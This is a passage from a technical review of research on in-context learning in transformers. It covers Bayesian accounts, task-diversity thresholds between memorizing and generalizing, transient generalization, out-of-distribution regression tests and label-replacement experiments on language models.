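Xie and colleagues tested the prediction about length on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage. Five short demonstrations gave 69.8% accuracy and five long ones 70.7%, even though the test passages were short. Ten different short demonstrations gave 71.4%, while repeating the same five twice gave 69.6%, so the extra text helped only when it contained new information. The differences are in the predicted direction but small, and many other accounts of in-context learning also imply that more text should help.

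The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. It is about mixtures of hidden Markov models, and it applies to a transformer only if the transformer has learned to imitate such a mixture. It also requires the prompt's concept to be one of the pretraining concepts.

### A synthetic test of the theory

To see whether imperfectly trained models behave similarly, Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset called GINC. Each hidden state combines an entity, such as a person, with a property, such as nationality, and the combination determines the token. The five concepts differ in how likely each property is to follow another. The training set contains about 10 million tokens across 1,000 documents. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and gave them prompts with up to 64 demonstrations of three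 to ten tokens each.

Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. When the training documents all came from one concept, accuracy stopped improving with more demonstrations. In-context learning also failed when token transitions in the training data were random, even though every possible transition appeared, which suggests that the mixture of concepts matters and not just variety. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as we would expect if the model's prior covered only the training concepts. But five is a very small number of tasks, so this failure tells us little about models trained on thousands.

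The comparison between architectures fits the theory less well. The table gives results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 ten-token demonstrations.

| Model | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the two larger transformers but did much better on prompts, so pretraining loss alone does not determine how a model handles prompts. Prompts are rare sequences, so errors on them add little to the loss, and the architecture has more influence on how the model handles them. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may benefit from their similarity to hidden Markov models.

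Reordering a set of four demonstrations also changed a four-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Some sensitivity to order is consistent with Bayesian inference. A predictor that treats demonstrations as exchangeable (their joint probability does not depend on their order) would ignore the ordering, but under a hidden Markov model each demonstration affects the probability of the next, so even the exact posterior predictive can vary somewhat with order. In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, then recovered as more were added. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar prompt format caused the initial drop.

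### Comparing a network's memory with a Bayesian agent's

The evidence so far concerns outputs. Ortega and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the memory of a well-trained network holds the sufficient statistics of the task. For a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the Bayesian probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), so the ideal memory is a grid of states, one for each pair of counts. When they trained a small LSTM on such tosses and plotted its memory states along their two main directions of variation, the plot resembled this grid.

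Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, replaced this visual comparison with a measurement. They chose 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, an LSTM predicted the next observation from a coin, a three-sided die, or a normal or exponential distribution with unknown parameters. The other four were two-armed slot-machine games like the one Wang and colleagues used in 2016. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had newly drawn parameters. After training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agent's, and in the games they earned nearly the same rewards. The ten training runs for each task started out differently but converged on the same behaviour.

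To compare internal structure, they borrowed the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if some fixed map matches every state of N to a state of M so that matched states produce the same outputs and, given the same input, lead to matched states. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Neural network states are continuous, so Mikulik and colleagues relaxed the definition. They fed the same inputs to the network and the Bayesian agent and trained a second small network to translate one's states into the other's. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs changed. Translating the LSTM's states into the Bayesian agent's worked very well, but in the other direction the outputs sometimes differed noticeably.

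The researchers attribute the asymmetry to redundancy in the LSTM's memory. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state, but they may leave the LSTM in two different states, since the training loss does not reward merging them. Both LSTM states can be mapped to the one Bayesian state, but a mapping in the other direction can produce only one of the two.

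The successful direction is weaker evidence than it appears. Untrained LSTMs often showed equally good matches between states, because a large random network tends to map each input history to a distinct internal state. A flexible translator can then recover the counts even from an untrained network. Once the counts are recoverable and the trained network's outputs already match the Bayesian ones, the outputs are almost certain to agree after translation, so their agreement adds little to the behavioural result.

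The other direction is a better test of mechanism because passing it requires the network to use the Bayesian statistics, not merely contain them. It places a state built from those statistics into the LSTM and checks whether the LSTM then makes the right prediction. The match was imperfect in this direction. Redundant memory may well be the reason, but the network could also be computing its predictions in another way. The tasks were also short and simple, with sufficient statistics of two to four numbers, and the networks were recurrent. A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens, so compressing them into a running summary is less necessary.

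### Separating approximation error from uncertainty

A model can make errors in context because it is a poor approximation of the Bayesian predictor, or because the demonstrations leave the task uncertain. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the two for regression tasks with squared error:

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains after the demonstrations, and no model can remove it. The two sum to the model's expected squared error, with no cross term, because the Bayesian prediction is the posterior mean and the correct answer's deviations from that mean average to zero.

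In the earlier example with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope has posterior mean 10/6 and variance 1/6 under the standard normal prior. At x = 3, the Bayesian prediction is 5 and the posterior variance is 9 × 1/6 = 1.5. One gradient step predicted 3, so its Bayes gap is (5 − 3)² = 4 and its expected squared error is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. More pretraining could remove the Bayes gap, but only more demonstrations could reduce the posterior variance.

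This identity holds for any bounded predictor, including a gradient step or a constant. It therefore cannot show that a transformer is Bayesian, despite the paper's title, although it does provide a way to measure how far from Bayesian it is. The paper's substantive claim about pretraining is an upper bound on the gap. With N training prompts of p demonstrations each, and m learned features, the bound is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

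m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where d is the dimension of a demonstration and α describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the prompt. More features reduce the first term but increase the second, which more data can offset.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove this bound only for transformers with uniform attention, whose queries and keys are all zero. Such a model converts each demonstration into a vector, averages the vectors with equal weights, and passes the average and the query input to a feed-forward network. Averaging loses nothing essential when the demonstrations are exchangeable, but it prevents the model from attending to some demonstrations more than others, as standard transformers can. Extending the bound to softmax attention is difficult because softmax attention weights depend on the prompt. The bound also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss on the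 training prompts.

The result about uncertainty does not depend on the architecture. When training mixes several families of tasks, such as linear and nonlinear regression, the posterior probability of the wrong families falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, if each demonstration favours the true family on average. The remaining difficulty is mostly in learning a function within that family. Tests with very short prompts therefore mainly measure whether a model can identify the family, and longer prompts are needed to measure learning within it.

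In experiments with a standard GPT-2 architecture, including softmax attention, the Bayes gap also generally shrank with more or longer training prompts. A formula in which N and p act together explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with at most 3% for formulas using only one of them. With a mixture of two families, about three demonstrations were often enough for the transformer to approach a Bayesian predictor given the correct family from the start.

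### What the model computes and how

This argument determines which function a model should compute, but not how the model computes it. In the coin example, a network could store a probability for every possible bias and update each one after every toss. It could also keep two counts and apply the formula (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), or look up the answer in a table indexed by the counts. All three methods give the same predictions, but only the first represents a posterior. Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayesian update as amortized, meaning that training does the inference in advance and produces a quick procedure that gives the same answers.

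Several recent papers try to rule out other explanations for the behavioural evidence. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so earlier work could not distinguish Bayesian computation from heuristics or memorized templates. It compares several architectures on tasks with a known posterior and too many possibilities to memorize. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trains 45 small models and tests them on held-out sequences. It keeps the version of each model that came closest to the exact Bayesian probabilities on validation data, so some of the models' agreement with those probabilities may reflect this selection.

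Feder and Urbanke calculated in advance how a Bayesian predictor would fail. They trained transformers on sequences whose tokens encode two independent Markov chains, then scrambled the token labels at test time. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only pairs of independent chains can never fully recover from this. They calculated that its lasting extra loss would be 2.237 bits per token in one setting. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. Matching such a specific failure is much stronger evidence that the transformer predicts like a Bayesian than matching a success would be, because any good predictor would succeed. They still caution that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

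The word "Bayesian" can also cover very different behaviour. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that four algorithms describe transformers trained on Markov chains, depending on the number of training tasks and the stage of training. All four are versions of the Bayesian predictor, with different priors and different statistics of the sequence. Researchers who choose the prior after seeing the results can make many predictors count as Bayesian. The account is testable only when they fix the prior beforehand, as they do in the synthetic experiments, but this is much harder for language models.

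The derivation constrains mechanisms to some extent, because a mechanism that discards information the posterior predictive depends on will have higher loss. The single gradient step that Zheng and colleagues analyzed is far from the Bayesian prediction, reaching on average only a fifth of the correct value. One linear attention layer learns this step because it can do no better. The deeper models that Akyürek and colleagues trained on noisy data matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty, as the derivation predicts for a network with enough capacity.

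## Controlled experiments on retrieving trained tasks and solving new ones

When the same tasks keep recurring in training, the memorizing predictor has the lowest training loss. A transformer that learned it could retrieve those tasks but could not solve new ones. Researchers can't directly check whether a transformer trained on text has learned this predictor, because they can't list the tasks in a large body of text or calculate what an ideal predictor would output for a given prompt. In synthetic experiments, they choose the tasks, so they can calculate the exact predictions of the memorizing and generalizing predictors and see which a trained transformer matches.

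### Two ideal predictors for linear regression

Raventós and colleagues did this for linear regression in 8 dimensions, where each task is a weight vector w. Each demonstration pairs a random input x with the target y = w · x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25, and a prompt contains up to 16 demonstrations. Before training, they drew M task vectors from a standard normal distribution, so M is the task diversity. Each training sequence reused one of these vectors, picked at random, with new inputs and noise.

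The memorizing predictor estimates the task by averaging the M stored vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Sᵢ is the summed squared error of the i-th vector on the demonstrations, and the weights pᵢ sum to 1. This calculation extends the earlier example with two stored slopes to longer lists and other noise levels. With no demonstrations, the estimate is the plain average of the list.

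The generalizing predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs, y holds the targets and I is the identity matrix. The stored vectors don't appear in this formula. Both formulas give the posterior mean of the task vector and differ only in the prior.

The two predictors converge as M grows, because a long enough list contains a vector close to any task. In eight dimensions, the list must be very long. After 15 demonstrations, ridge regression is still uncertain about each coordinate by roughly 0.2. About one random slope in ten lies within 0.2 of a typical slope in one dimension, but only about one random vector in 130 million lies within 0.2 of a typical eight-dimensional vector in every coordinate. With lists of a few thousand or tens of thousands of vectors, an experiment can therefore distinguish the two predictors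 by their behavior on new tasks.

### A threshold in the number of training tasks

The main model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer. The researchers trained separate copies at many levels of task diversity, each on 128 million sequences. They tested each copy on its training tasks and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the transformer's errors closely tracked those of the memorizing predictor. It did as well as possible on the trained tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones, as a retrieval account predicts. This also fits Xie and colleagues' finding that models trained on only five concepts failed on new ones.

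Above 64 tasks, the transformer began to outperform the memorizing predictor on new tasks and to fall short of the best possible performance on trained ones. The change was gradual, so the researchers looked for a threshold by testing the effect of more training data. Below 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, raising the number of sequences per training step from 256 to 512 and then 1,024 moved the transformer's predictions towards those of the memorizing predictor. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks onwards, extra data moved the predictions towards ridge regression on both trained and new tasks, even though we would expect more practice on a fixed set of tasks to make a model more specialized in them. Doubling the number of training steps also put the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

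This result is surprising because the memorizing predictor still has the lower training loss at that point. With 2¹⁵ training tasks, the model had seen each vector in roughly 3,900 sequences, yet it learned to solve new tasks about as well as any predictor can.

Raventós and colleagues considered two less interesting explanations. One was that the transformer might be memorizing the vectors imprecisely, which would blur its prior and help it on new tasks by accident. To test this, they replaced each stored vector in the memorizing predictor with a small bell curve and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this blurred version.

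Alternatively, the models above the threshold may have needed more training. The researchers trained a smaller four-layer model, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹², for up to two million steps. With fewer tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away. Each doubling of the number of tasks delayed this turning point by about 40%. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, the turning point disappeared, and the model kept approaching ridge regression until the end of the run. A 40% delay would not have pushed the turning point beyond the end of training, so the learning process seems to change near the threshold. However, the runs were finite, and the learning rate fell to zero by the end, which makes late changes harder to see.

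They also averaged the weights of models trained on many tasks with those of models trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. The averaged models had almost the same loss as the originals, whereas averaging with models trained on few tasks raised the loss considerably. The models trained on many tasks therefore seem to have learned much the same solution as those trained on an unlimited supply.

The threshold depends on the problem and the model:

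- **Dimension.** It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it grew about in proportion to the dimension. The number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the memorizing predictor fell further behind as the dimension rose.
- **Weight decay.** This penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, at the cost of less accurate predictions.
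- **Model size.** Making the smaller model wider or deeper raised its threshold. Making the main model wider had no effect.

The last two results suggest that a model generalizes partly because memorizing is hard. A larger model can memorize more tasks, and weight decay makes memorizing harder.

### What "non-Bayesian" means here

Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian inference with a normal prior, but Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian in their title because the transformer departs from the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the actual training distribution, a list of M vectors. That predictor has the lowest training loss, so the models above the threshold have not minimized theirs, and the log-loss argument does not guarantee that they would.

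The experiments therefore refute the claim that a model's prior is simply the list of its training tasks, but not the broader claim that the model behaves as if it had some prior. A statistician who saw 32,768 vectors drawn from a bell curve might well summarize them as a bell curve and expect the next one to be new, and the transformers above the threshold make similar predictions.

### Generalization that appears and later fades

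The turning points in the smaller model's training show that a transformer can learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability, which is called transient generalization. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They credited an earlier paper by Panwar and colleagues with first observing it in linear regression. They trained two-layer transformers on almost the same problem, with half the noise variance. Their task lists were nested, so all the models had one task in common.

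Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then turned towards the memorizing predictor, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. With very few tasks, the models went straight to memorizing. With 362 tasks or more, they went straight to ridge regression and stayed there, and with 182 or 256 they ended somewhere in between. These numbers are much lower than the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but the models were different, and Carroll and colleagues classified models by where they ended up, not by the effect of additional data.

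Carroll and colleagues recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training, then extracted the main directions in which these predictions varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression. The extraction did not use either of these ideal predictors, so this is good evidence that the difference between them describes something real about training. However, the first two directions together accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of what changed.

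Why would training find a solution with a higher loss first, and abandon it later? Carroll and colleagues borrow an answer from the theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights. After n training examples, that theory ranks solutions by approximately

n × loss + λ × log n

with lower scores preferred. The quantity λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity and is roughly the number of parameters that a solution really uses. Suppose that memorizing lowers the loss by 0.001 but raises λ by 50. The simpler solution has the better score until n reaches about 670,000, and then memorizing overtakes it. If more tasks halve the loss advantage and double the extra complexity, the switch comes at about 3 million examples.

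Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference over weights, so the formula is only an analogy. Carroll and colleagues measured the quantities in it and found that they behaved roughly as expected. As the number of tasks grew, the loss advantage of memorizing shrank and the memorizing models became more complex. Their complexity overtook that of the ridge-like models at about the task diversity where transient generalization begins. It levelled off above 32 tasks, which surprised the researchers and may mean that the models memorized incompletely. The formula also implies that memorization should always replace ridge regression eventually, but above the threshold it never did. They leave open whether the models lacked capacity, needed more training, had lost some of their ability to change, or do not follow the Bayesian pattern.

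*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports transience outside regression too, in transformers trained on a finite mixture of Markov chains. Describing these models requires four predictors, because a predictor can either memorize or generalize, and can use the frequencies of either single tokens or token pairs. The paper describes each model's output as a weighted blend of the four, fitting the weights separately for each combination of training amount and task diversity. This describes the competition between strategies but doesn't explain why the weights change.

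### Trading a strategy's loss against its complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict those weights with a single equation. They trained transformers in three settings, each with its own memorizing predictor and generalizing predictor.

| Setting | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns: predict the next ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions | Averages over the urns seen in training | Counts the balls of each type so far and adds one to each count |
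| Linear regression | Averages over the stored vectors | Ridge regression |
| Classification: label a noisy copy of an item in the prompt | Uses the item-label pairs seen in training | Uses the labels of similar items in the prompt |

In all three settings, training on more tasks moved the models from memorizing to generalizing, and at intermediate task diversity, longer training moved them back to memorizing. The urn models had only one layer and never formed induction heads, so this transience does not depend on them.

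The equation treats training as a second level of Bayesian inference. At the lower level, each predictor infers the task from the prompt. At the upper level, training infers which predictor to use. The transformer's output is then

p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalizing prediction)

and the odds of memorizing after N training steps are given by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

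The first term is the evidence for memorizing. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalizing predictor's. N is raised to a power because Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks learn less from each step than an ideal Bayesian learner would. The second term favors simpler predictors. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which they estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so K_M grows with task diversity while K_G stays the same.

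Early in training, the evidence is weak and the simpler, generalizing predictor dominates. As N grows, the evidence accumulates and memorizing takes over. Setting the odds to even gives the time of the switch:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for instance, the exponent would be 2. Doubling the complexity difference and halving the loss advantage would then delay the switch sixteenfold. Adding tasks increases the complexity difference and reduces the loss advantage, so the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors barely differ, N* can become too large to reach in practice.

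The equation has only three free parameters, α, β and γ. For each of 72 configurations with different layer widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions, the researchers fitted these parameters to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs and predicted the transformer's outputs at the others. On average, the equation accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions in linear regression, and it agreed with their answers 92% of the time in classification. For balls and urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. The calculated probability of memorizing also correlated at 0.98 or higher with a direct measure of how close each model was to the two predictors, which the researchers had not used to fit the equation.

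This is a demanding test, because the equation had to predict training conditions it was not fitted to, and dropping its assumptions about complexity and learning speed made it less accurate. The account also explains why wider models memorized more. Their fitted β was smaller, which means a weaker penalty on complexity. But the tests used only sequences from the training tasks, so they do not show that the equation predicts behaviour on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that compressed program length is a crude measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. Finally, the network may not run both predictors and mix their answers, even if a blend of the two matches its outputs.

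Wurgaft and colleagues found that models keep drifting slowly towards memorizing even at high task diversity, which conflicts with the results of Raventós and colleagues. The diversity threshold would then mark only where the drift becomes too slow to notice. The two findings may be compatible, because Raventós and colleagues measured a model's distance to ridge regression, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues measured whether it was closer to ridge regression or to the memorizing predictor. At high diversity these two predictors are close together, so a model whose errors are still shrinking can approach both while its relative position shifts slightly towards the memorizing one. The disagreement makes little practical difference for realistic amounts of training, but it matters for theory. If the drift never stops, the ability to solve new tasks is a stage of training that can last a very long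 time, and explaining it doesn't require a sharp change in the algorithm.

Wurgaft and colleagues also argue that we should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and that it is approximately Bayesian if we assume a preference for simplicity and slow learning from data. This is reasonable as long as the assumptions lead to testable predictions, as theirs did. Their claim is also weaker than the one Raventós and colleagues rejected, because the prior includes whatever makes some predictors easier for a network to learn.

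### Recovering a model's prior from its own continuations

All these studies compare a transformer's predictions with those of a few candidate predictors. Agreement may not settle which prior the transformer has, because different posteriors can give the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) illustrates this with a two-dimensional regression task and a single demonstration, with input (1, 1) and target 1. One prior is a normal distribution. The other, called spike-and-slab, gives each coefficient a substantial chance of being about zero. Both posteriors have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the input (1, −1). Under the normal prior, values near 0 are the most likely. Under the spike-and-slab prior, the probability forms two humps, one on either side of 0, because probably only one of the coefficients is far from zero. The squared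 difference between the two predictions, which is the measure Raventós and colleagues used, is zero.

Comparing whole probability distributions for the next token helps in this example but does not always solve the problem. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. So does a coin that always lands on the same side, if that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Only later tosses distinguish the two, because the fair coin produces a mixture of heads and tails while the other repeats its first result.

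Aswadi and colleagues use continuations in just this way, with a method called predictive Monte Carlo:

1. Give the model a prompt and let it generate a long continuation, sampling each token from its own predictions and feeding it back in.
2. Estimate the task from the completed sequence, for example by the share of heads or by a least-squares fit.
3. Repeat this many times and collect the estimates.

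The spread of the estimates approximates the model's posterior over tasks, and the same procedure with an empty prompt gives its prior. The justification is de Finetti's theorem. An exchangeable sequence behaves as though someone had first drawn a hidden task and then generated every item independently from it, and a long enough sequence reveals that task. For regression, the researchers supplied random inputs and had the model generate only the targets, which they had to divide into bins so that the model could output probabilities to sample from.

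In the first test, a transformer was trained on coins whose bias was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With an empty prompt, the recovered prior was close to uniform. After 32 tosses with 5 heads, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18. The model had therefore learned the right prior and updated it correctly, which comparing single predictions could not have established.

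They then applied the method to linear regression, balls and urns, and Markov chains. A regression model trained on 8 tasks had a prior concentrated around those 8 task vectors, and on prompts from the training tasks, its posterior matched that of the memorizing predictor. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization also appeared in the recovered posteriors. For balls and urns, the shift from memorizing to generalizing was visible in the posteriors but not in the predictions at the prompt length they used. So the main findings of the earlier studies are not artefacts of comparing predictions, and the new method can detect changes that don't show up in predictions.

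On prompts from new tasks, the posterior recovered from the regression model matched neither the memorizing posterior nor the generalizing one. The model may have been doing something else, or the method may have failed. The method requires the model's own continuations to be at least eventually exchangeable, and a trained transformer only approximates the distribution that guarantees this. Attempts to check this condition in a related model have been inconclusive. Aswadi and colleagues do not know which explanation is right, or whether the method would work on large language models.

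A posterior recovered in this way summarizes how the model would continue its prompts, and the network need not represent it anywhere.

### Tests beyond the training distribution

The "new" tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A general-purpose algorithm should also work when that distribution changes. Hill, Eyre and Creager (*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, 2025) tested this on noise-free regression with 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations. During training, all inputs came from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, so they never varied along the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it. The task vectors could still point in any direction.

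The transformer worked well only on inputs from the training subspace, whereas ordinary least squares works equally well in any subspace, given enough demonstrations. The transformer's error was far higher on inputs from the ten missing directions, and when the researchers mixed the two kinds of input, the error rose gradually with the unfamiliar share. Its errors also didn't match those of least squares run on only the familiar part of each input. Restricting the task vectors instead of the inputs during training gave very similar results.

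These failures count against ordinary least squares, textbook gradient descent and ridge regression with an equal penalty in every direction, if any of these is meant to describe the transformer on all inputs. Whether they also count against the Bayesian account depends on what the researchers restricted. When the task vectors all come from one subspace, a Bayesian predictor with the training prior gives no probability to tasks outside it and would fail on them too, so this half of the experiment does not count against inference with that prior. The Bayesian baseline of Hill and colleagues has the same variance in all 20 directions, so it is a generalizing predictor for a wider distribution than the model saw.

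When training inputs are restricted to a subspace, the training prior does cover every task vector, and the exact Bayesian formula would handle new inputs. The transformer fails on them, so it did not learn that formula in full generality. The training loss is the same for all predictors that agree on the training subspace, so training did not favor the general formula. A learned gradient step would have the same problem. Ahn and colleagues found that training sets a separate step size for each input direction, and inputs that never vary in some direction give no information about the right step size there.

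Hill and colleagues also found a gap on familiar prompts. Once there were more demonstrations than dimensions, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. They take this as clear evidence that transformers do not emulate least squares, but the gap may instead reflect limited precision. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the squared error of transformers stops falling at around 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of simple algorithms such as gradient descent. Their transformers also struggled to learn precise multiplication, which any implementation of least squares would need. A transformer that carried out the right algorithm with imprecise arithmetic would show the same gap, so the failures on new directions are much better evidence that transformers do not emulate least squares.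 *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) separates two possible causes of the imprecision, an architecture that cannot express a precise algorithm and training that fails to find one.

The activations also differed between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. In the last layer, activations for prompts from the training subspace varied mostly along the same two directions. Hill and colleagues used this pattern to define a region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. It contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of prompts from the directions missing from training. For a model trained on all 20 dimensions, both figures were above 91%. The pattern could be used to detect when a prompt is outside the range where a model's in-context learning works, though the main tests used only small regression models.

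Broader training data can remove some of these failures. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* proves that a single layer of linear attention, trained on tasks from several subspaces together, can generalize to subspaces at any angle between them. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, also study how the transition to solving tasks outside the training distribution depends on a model's depth and the dimension of the problem. The variety of directions in the training tasks therefore matters as well as their number. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a few dozen random task vectors were enough to span all eight dimensions, but the models needed thousands more before they generalized.

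The limits are similar when the new tasks are different kinds of function. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on some families of mathematical functions and tested it on others. They concluded that the model selects a function from the range of hypotheses it acquired in pretraining. This is a much weaker limit than retrieval from a list of trained functions, because the range can include functions that never occurred in training. An optimizer would share this limit, since gradient descent on a linear model can fit only straight lines.

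## Task recognition and task learning in label experiments on language models

Researchers have no exact memorizing predictor to compare language models with, but they can change the labels in a prompt and see whether the model's answers change. Wrong labels should reduce a model's accuracy only slightly if it uses the demonstrations just to recognize a familiar task, whereas a model that learns the mapping from the demonstrations should follow their labels even when they are wrong.

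### One prompt with four sets of labels

Most of these experiments keep a prompt's inputs and layout but replace the labels. Here is a small sentiment prompt in the four usual versions.

| Review | Correct | Random | Arbitrary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | negative | foo | negative |
| Two hours I will never get back | negative | negative | bar | positive |
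| The whole cast is superb | positive | positive | foo | negative |
| Dull from start to finish | negative | positive | bar | positive |
| Query: I would happily watch it again | *positive* | *positive* | *foo* | *negative* |

The last row gives the answer of interest in each test. Random labels contain no information about the mapping, so a model that still answers "positive" must be relying on its training. It only has to recognize that the inputs are film reviews and that the labels are "positive" and "negative". Arbitrary symbols remove that clue, so the model can arrive at "foo" only by using the pairs. Flipped labels contradict prior knowledge, so a model that answers "negative" has followed the demonstrations.

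Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two abilities that these tests try to separate. Task recognition is the part of in-context performance that does not need correctly paired inputs and labels. A model that could only recognize tasks would satisfy

p(answer | query, pairs) = p(answer | query, inputs, labels)

where the right-hand side contains the inputs and the labels as two separate collections. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change such a model's answers. Task learning is picking up from the demonstrations an input-label mapping that prior knowledge does not supply.

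### Random labels and the dispute over them

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3. They got answers from each model in two ways: the direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and the channel method compares the probabilities of the input given each label. They used 16 demonstrations per prompt and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they tested the two largest models on only six of these. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

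Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. When the demonstrations' inputs were unrelated sentences from another source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. With the direct method, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how to lay out an answer, while the mapping from inputs to labels comes from pretraining. They wrote that if learning means capturing the input-label mapping in the demonstrations, their findings suggest that these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

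This fits the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the inputs, as well as the labels, are evidence about the latent task. But the effect of wrong labels varies widely between datasets. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets and measured each model's sensitivity, the slope of a straight line fitted to its accuracy as the share of correct labels changed. The average sensitivity was as high as 0.309, which means that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every point of label correctness lost. On individual datasets, sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for a hate speech dataset. On that dataset, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was 80 points less accurate with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Its accuracy with wrong labels was therefore at most 20%, so it can't have been ignoring them.

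The same paper measures how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

If these accuracies are 85%, 75% and 60%, the ratio is 10/25, or 0.4, so random labels lose 40% of the benefit. This ratio varied as widely as the slope. On most datasets with slopes below 0.1, the models did little better than guessing. In those cases, low sensitivity is poor evidence for recognition, because a model that can't do the task has little accuracy to lose.

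Accuracy can also miss the effect of random labels. If they lower the probability of "positive" for a favourable review from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still answers correctly and its accuracy stays the same. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. They tested models from the open LLaMA and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that fitted into the context.

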